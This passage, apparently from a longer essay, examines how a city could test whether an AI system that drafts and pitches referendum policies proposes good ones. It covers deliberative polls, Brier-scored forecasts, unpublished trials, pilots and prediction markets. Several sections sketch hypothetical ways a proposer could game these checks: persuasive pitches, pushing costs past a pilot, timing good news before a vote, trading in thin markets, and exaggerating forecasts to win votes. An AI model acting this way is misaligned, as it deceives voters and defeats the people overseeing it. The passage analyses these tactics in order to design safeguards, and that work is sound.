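Mistakes that evaluators share with voters have the opposite effect. Suppose the evaluators read the optimised pitches before grading 100 good and 100 bad proposals. They approve all the good ones, but also 40 of the 75 bad ones that persuaded the voters. The proposals they grade as good then win 93% of the time, and those they grade as bad win 58%. They would report a ratio of 1.6 when the real one is 1.2, and so underestimate the harm done by the pitches. Evaluators can reduce this risk by grading every proposal before anyone writes a pitch for it, although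 a system that writes the proposal can make the policy text itself persuasive.

Experience with a system doesn't necessarily protect evaluators. In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people had four conversations with an AI adviser that was always right or always wrong. In a fifth, it argued against a correct answer they were almost certain of. When people had been told the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable adviser changed 67% of minds and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance. An evaluator who reads hundreds of pitches but never learns how the policies turned out is in the same position as the people without feedback.

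## Tests against a standard outside the vote

Evaluators who vary the pitch still need another way to tell which proposals are good. They can ask people what they think after careful discussion, or find out what each policy does.

### Comparing an AI's influence with deliberation

A deliberative poll measures how opinion changes when people learn about an issue and discuss it. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them talk in small groups and question competing experts. Then they survey the same people again.

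*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses four American deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023 as a standard for judging conversations with AI. The polls had between 393 and 962 participants each and covered 65 proposals, including a wealth tax, ranked-choice voting, new nuclear plants and limits on romantic chatbots. The researchers asked 4,088 Americans to rate some of these proposals from 0 to 10, then randomly assigned each person to one of six models, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed the policies with the model, and the rest talked about travel. Everyone then rated the proposals again.

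According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the researchers' only instruction to the model in the policy conversations was to keep its name and maker secret. They did not tell it to persuade anyone, and they encouraged participants to use it as a discussion partner for exploring their own views. About 44% of the people who discussed policy said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views.

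Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the AI conversations. The association was unlikely to be chance for both the questions on American politics (p = 0.02) and those on chatbots (p = 0.01), and it held within groups defined by party or by initial opinion. People who talked with a chatbot about travel showed no such pattern, so merely using a chatbot or thinking about the questions doesn't explain it.

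Unlike deliberation, the AI conversations clearly didn't bring people's opinions closer together. Deliberation reduced the standard deviation of people's ratings by 0.13 points, while the AI conversations increased it by 0.10 to 0.11. Deliberation also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, and the AI conversations left it about the same. The evidence that the AI conversations pushed people apart is weak, because chance could explain the difference in spread from the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which someone with opposing views is less likely to do.

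The six models had similar effects on opinion, although participants liked some much more than others. They rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 lower on most measures. A city therefore couldn't learn much about a chatbot's influence by asking residents whether they enjoyed talking to it.

Evaluators who wanted to use this method on an AI proposer would have to repeat the experiment with the system trying to win votes. They would also need to compare the average shift in opinion as well as the correlation. Suppose the system shifts opinion exactly as deliberation would, then adds one point of support to every proposal. The correlation with the deliberative polls would still be perfect, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect a correlation, but the extra point could let many bad proposals win.

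Hewitt and colleagues warn against using the benchmark as a training target. A model could move opinion in the same direction as deliberation by different means. An AI might also sometimes inform people better than a deliberative poll does, and training would penalise it for doing so. A developer could also train a model to reproduce the 65 known shifts without making it any fairer on a new question.

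### Whether deliberative polls deserve to be the standard

For a new congestion charge, a city would have to hold its own deliberative poll. If 58% of residents who read the AI's leaflet supported the charge, but only 46% of those who deliberated did, the city would have reason to doubt that a win reflected informed opinion. This standard is close to Estlund's example of agreement after free and reasoned discussion.

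Fishkin and Luskin, who designed the method, make a weaker claim. In *Fishkin and Luskin respond to Lupia part 2*, they say only that such deliberation is *relevant* to what a public might want if it learned and talked more before voting. They were replying to Arthur Lupia, whose study of Californian insurance measures found that a simple cue could stand in for detailed knowledge. In the full version, *Fishkin and Luskin reply to Lupia*, they argue that the opinion changes in their polls challenge much of his work. If such cues gave people the views they would hold after study, deliberation should change those views little.

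A city can use the method without settling that dispute in general. If residents and deliberators support the charge at about the same rate, it matters less whether residents relied on shortcuts. If the two groups differ widely, someone should find out why.

In openDemocracy's *The problems of deliberative polls*, Lupia also objects that many people decline the invitation to take part. He suggests that organisers commit in advance to measures of how representative their sample is. Fishkin replies in *Representativeness*, discussing a poll on the European Union. He concedes that the participants may have liked the EU slightly more than other people did, but points out that they changed their minds on many issues, in directions that nobody he knew had predicted. This is a reasonable answer if evaluators use only the direction of change, but it is less convincing if they use the final level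 of support, or if people who accept such invitations are unusually willing to change their minds.

A deeper worry is that the process may give participants different information without making them better informed. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can do this neutrally. For an AI-drafted charge, the briefing might repeat the proposer's own traffic forecast.

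The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that small deliberative groups shouldn't have the power to make decisions, because most citizens take no part in them. Fishkin (2020), in *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, defends such groups. Lafont's objection concerns authority, so it has little force against a poll that only advises evaluators. But publishing the poll's result before the referendum would lead some residents to vote as the deliberators had, and the vote would no longer be separate evidence. Those residents would also not have deliberated themselves. *Of Scale and Straw Men* (2005) records agreement between Fishkin, Luskin and one of their critics that watching such an event on television is different from taking part.

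A deliberative poll is therefore a fairly good guide to what informed residents would want. It is much weaker evidence about whether the charge will reduce traffic, because even after an evening with experts, residents can only predict its effects.

### Scoring the proposer's forecasts

A city can check the effects an AI proposer promises if it requires the system to state them as numbers. An outside body, such as the city's auditor, should write the forecast questions, since a proposer might choose to forecast only what is almost certain to happen. For a congestion charge, the auditor might ask whether traffic in the zone will be at least 15% lower in the first year than it would have been without the charge. The auditor also specifies the data and the method before anyone votes. The system gives a probability for each event, and the auditor records it. If the charge passes, the auditor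 measures the results and scores the forecasts.

The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the system makes four forecasts about the charge:

| Event in the first year | Forecast | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
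| Traffic falls by at least 15% | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| The charge raises at least £20 million after costs | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Buses get at least 5% faster | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Visits to shops in the zone fall by more than 3% | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |

The system's average penalty is 0.34, worse than if it had forecast 50% every time, although it was right about traffic and revenue. Most of the penalty comes from playing down the risk of harm to shops. If the system had put that risk at 60%, its average would have been 0.18.

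The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. If the system's own estimate is a 70% chance that buses will speed up and it reports that figure, its expected score is 0.21. If it reports 95% to impress voters, its expected score is 0.27. But that small penalty comes a year after the referendum, and it won't deter a system whose training rewards wins much more heavily. The auditor also can't score forecasts about charges that voters reject.

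A Brier score measures only the accuracy of predictions, so a system could score very well with a terrible policy if it correctly predicted every harm the charge would do. The auditor therefore also has to compare the measured results with a target set before the vote, such as time savings worth more than the charge's running costs.

Measuring a policy's results means estimating what would have happened without the policy, which proved difficult in Manhattan. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) describes one way to do this, using five policy changes that affected a fact-checking system on the Chinese social network Weibo. The researchers fitted a statistical model to activity before each change and projected it forward. If actual activity was more than 20% above or below the projection, they recorded an increase or a decrease. Language models and 12 people then answered the same 40 forecasting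 questions without seeing any later data.

A city should copy that last precaution, but not everything else the researchers did. They settled on 20% after checking how it would divide the answers, and an auditor who did the same could turn a failure into a success. Their 40 questions also came from only five events, so one event could affect many answers. Similarly, one recession could spoil all four forecasts about the congestion charge. A proposer therefore needs a record over many policies before its score means much.

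### How well people and AI predict policy trials

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that, on general forecasting questions, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the AI systems may be copying prices from betting markets. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten the market prices they were given. An AI system forecasting the effects of a new congestion charge would have no market price to copy unless the city set up a market for it.

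Predicting a policy's effect is a different task from predicting an event, and the best evidence on it comes from forecasts of randomised trials. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. People overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast still predicted well which effects would be larger. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident people were less accurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) likewise found that behavioural scientists overestimate how well their interventions work.

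Language models also overestimate effects. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. It predicted the effects about as accurately as people's pooled forecasts did, but exaggerated their size, roughly twofold according to Steve Bickley, an economist who wasn't involved in the study. The model's and people's predictions combined were more accurate than either alone.

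Newer models do better on real programmes. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked models to predict the results of economics studies, nearly all randomised trials, from their published plans. She used only studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The table covers 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. Errors are measured in standard deviations of the outcome, then squared and averaged, so lower is better.

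| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 39% lower than that of the better simple rule. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. For every model except GPT-5.1, the ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so 75–83% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges also tended to have larger errors.

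An AI proposer that can forecast this well could use that skill to design better charges. It could also give voters honest forecasts if something made it do so.

A good average may hide large errors about a particular policy. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model was 78% accurate overall but almost always wrong about 18% of the conclusions.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two vaccination trials, one in Sweden and one in Ghana. In Sweden, a cash payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among participants whose results the researchers had held back. Four models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. This doesn't contradict Vivalt's findings, because the researchers used older and mostly small models and had them simulate individual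 participants instead of forecasting the effect directly. But a city assessing one charge needs to know how wrong the forecast might be in its own case, and it can't learn that from an average over dozens of studies.

### Trials with unpublished results

Vivalt's method suggests a way to test votes without waiting years. Researchers often finish a trial months before they publish it. During those months, they know which version of a policy worked better, but the voters and the AI system don't have access to the result.

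Suppose researchers have tried two schemes for helping unemployed people find work. Evaluators give an AI system both designs, and it writes a pitch for the one it chooses. A panel votes between the two, and the researchers then reveal the results. Repeating this over many trials would show how often the system's winning proposals were the better ones. It would also supply the proposals of known quality that the crossed experiment needs, with much less risk that the pitch influences evaluators' grades.

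Some of the material already exists. The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects forecasts of research results, has invited predictions about tax exemptions on food in Papua New Guinea and subsidised rice seeds for farmers in India. But evaluators might struggle to find enough trials. Vivalt began with 100 candidate records from 2026 and ended up with 36 usable papers, and comparing the pass rates of good and bad proposals could easily require more than that. Few of the effects in her sample were harmful, so "bad" would often have to mean that a programme did too little to justify its cost.

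Results can also leak through conference talks, abstracts or earlier drafts. Vivalt searched for such disclosures, turned off the models' web access and prompted the models for any results they had memorized. They reproduced none from the papers she kept, but some from papers she had excluded. Evaluators would need to take similar precautions and keep voters from looking up the trial.

The main limitation of such a test is that the AI system can propose only policies that somebody has already tested. A strong record on job programmes would be some reason to trust a congestion charge it proposes. But the charge might use a pricing scheme unlike anything in the trials, and a trial with a few thousand volunteers can't show what happens when a whole city changes its habits.

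### Pilots and second votes

A city can learn about one particular charge by trying it. A pilot limits the policy to a short period or a small area. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless voters or legislators renew it. Either can lead to a second vote by people who have lived with the policy, as in Stockholm and, on a tiny scale, in the investment game.

The second vote is useful because residents have new evidence that didn't come from the proposer. A sunset clause also ends the charge unless its supporters win again. Without the clause, opponents would have to organise a repeal, and a mediocre charge could survive because few people care enough to remove it.

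A small pilot can be badly misleading. In Ghana, Batistoni and colleagues compared a pilot sample with the larger group they had held back:

| Payment for vaccination | Effect in the pilot, in points | Effect in the larger group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Low | +22.4 | +13.3 |
| High | −6.9 | +11.2 |

A government that relied on the pilot would have concluded that the larger payment discouraged vaccination. The pilot tested each payment in only ten or eleven villages, and vaccination rates varied widely between villages regardless of payment. Forecasting no effect would have been slightly more accurate than relying on the pilot.

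Traffic is noisy too. Suppose a charge cuts traffic by 4%, but weather and roadworks give the pilot's estimate a standard error of five percentage points. About one such pilot in five would show traffic rising. A city could reduce the error by running the pilot for longer, or by switching the charge on and off in randomly chosen weeks, but switching would miss slower changes, such as people moving closer to work.

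A proposer can also exploit timing. A system that learned from renewal votes might schedule free buses for the pilot year and the higher fees for the year after. Since voters tend to remember recent events best, it might also place the good news in the last few months before the vote. The city can guard against this by charging the final prices during the pilot and having someone other than the proposer choose the date of the second vote.

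### Betting on the results

Prediction markets pay people for being right about the future. In the simplest kind, traders buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 70 cents, traders are in effect giving the event a 70% chance.

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes that people keep voting on goals but use betting markets to choose policies. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and traders would bet on how each policy would affect it. A policy would become law when market prices clearly indicated that it would raise welfare. Hanson argues that markets draw out what people know because anyone who spots a mistake can profit by correcting it. He cites betting markets that predicted printer sales better than Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts.

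A city could use the idea to check a referendum, without letting traders decide the outcome, by opening two markets where traders bet on an index of residents' welfare. Bets in the first market count only if the charge passes, and bets in the second count only if it fails. Traders in the market that doesn't count get their money back. If the index trades at 58 in the first market and 60 in the second, traders seem to expect the charge to do harm. A comfortable lead in the polls would then look more like evidence that the charge was pitched well than evidence that it is good policy.

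The prices may not mean that, however. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight argues that such markets measure what tends to *accompany* a decision, which may not be what the decision causes. Suppose the index will be 70 in a strong economy and 50 in a weak one, both equally likely, and that the charge lowers it by 2 in either case. If voters pass the charge 80% of the time in a strong economy and 20% of the time in a weak one, the correct prices are:

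| How the city decides | Index if the charge passes | Index if it fails | Apparent effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum | 64 | 54 | +10 | −2 |
| Coin toss | 58 | 60 | −2 | −2 |

The traders have made no mistake, because a win raises the probability that the economy is strong, and that outweighs the harm from the charge. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same point with an imaginary market on whether electing Hillary Clinton would lead to nuclear war.

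Hanson answers in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem, as the second row shows. A city could decide one measure in twenty by lottery and refund every bet on the others. But then a trader who studied the congestion charge for a month would have a 95% chance of earning nothing from the work. Residents might also object to a charge adopted by lottery instead of by vote.

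A proposer could also interfere with the market. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* examines a version that chooses whichever proposals traders expect to raise the value of a digital asset. It describes ways a proposer can push up the price for "pass" without creating matching value, and concludes that people still have to review proposals. An AI system with money to trade could do something similar in a small city market.

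Few people may want to bet on a congestion charge. *Mantic Monday*, a regular column on forecasting, complains that sports betting draws traders away from important questions that take years to settle or are hard to judge, such as whether building more homes lowers rents. The choice of index is another problem. The economist Tyler Cowen has objected that values and beliefs can't be separated so easily, and Hanson (2013) himself works through 33 design issues in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*

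### Choosing between the tests

The tests differ in what they count as a good policy and in how a proposer could learn to do well on them without writing better policies.

| Test | Time needed | Cost | Standard of quality | How a proposer could learn to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with old deliberative polls | Weeks | Low | The direction in which informed discussion moved people | Easily, by learning the published shifts |
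| New deliberative poll | Months | High | What residents want after discussion | With difficulty, unless it supplies the briefing |
| Scored forecasts | A year or more | Moderate | Accurate promises, plus a target set in advance | Fairly easily, by proposing only predictable policies |
| Trials with unpublished results | Weeks | Low, because others paid for the trials | Whatever the trial measured | With difficulty, as long as the results stay secret |
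| Pilot and second vote | Months or years | High | What residents approve after experience | Fairly easily, by delaying the costs |
| Prediction market | Weeks for a price, years for a payout | Moderate | The index on which bets depend | Fairly easily, by trading in a small market |

Trials with unpublished results look like the best way to assess a proposer before a city relies on it. They are quick, and a system that learned to predict their results would have learned something useful. They can't test the charge itself, so a city that can afford a pilot should still run one. Scored forecasts make the pilot more informative, because the auditor can check whether the system predicted the problems that residents found.

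### Policies that none of these tests reaches

Some policies take effect too slowly for their results to show whether the AI system that proposed them forecasts well. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people made predictions about long-term risks to humanity. By mid-2025, it could assess accuracy on only 38 near-term questions, according to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. A pension reform that an AI system drafts this year may have its main effects in the 2050s, when several newer systems will have replaced that one. A Brier score for its forecasts of those effects would come too late to help anyone decide whether to trust it now.

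Forecasts of rare events are hard to score even when the events could happen tomorrow. Suppose a city has a 1% chance of a severe flood each year. An honest forecaster who says 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, while a careless one who says 0% has an expected score of 0.0100 (lower is better). Yet the careless forecaster gets the better score in 99 years out of 100. A pilot is no more useful, because a weak levee looks the same as a sound one in a year without a flood.

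Other policies have effects that people can measure but value differently. If a congestion charge saves commuters an hour a week and costs a low-paid cleaner £10, an auditor can confirm both figures without settling whether the charge is fair. A deliberative poll comes closest to a test of fairness, since it can show whether people still disagree after hearing one another. But someone who thinks the charge violates a right won't accept a majority of deliberators as the standard, any more than they would accept a majority of voters.

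When a policy takes years to show results, a city can judge it by early signs instead, such as whether workers save more in the first year of a pension reform. But the city must then assume that these signs predict the later benefits. An AI system rewarded for the early signs would also have an incentive to find policies that improve them, whether or not workers retire with more money.
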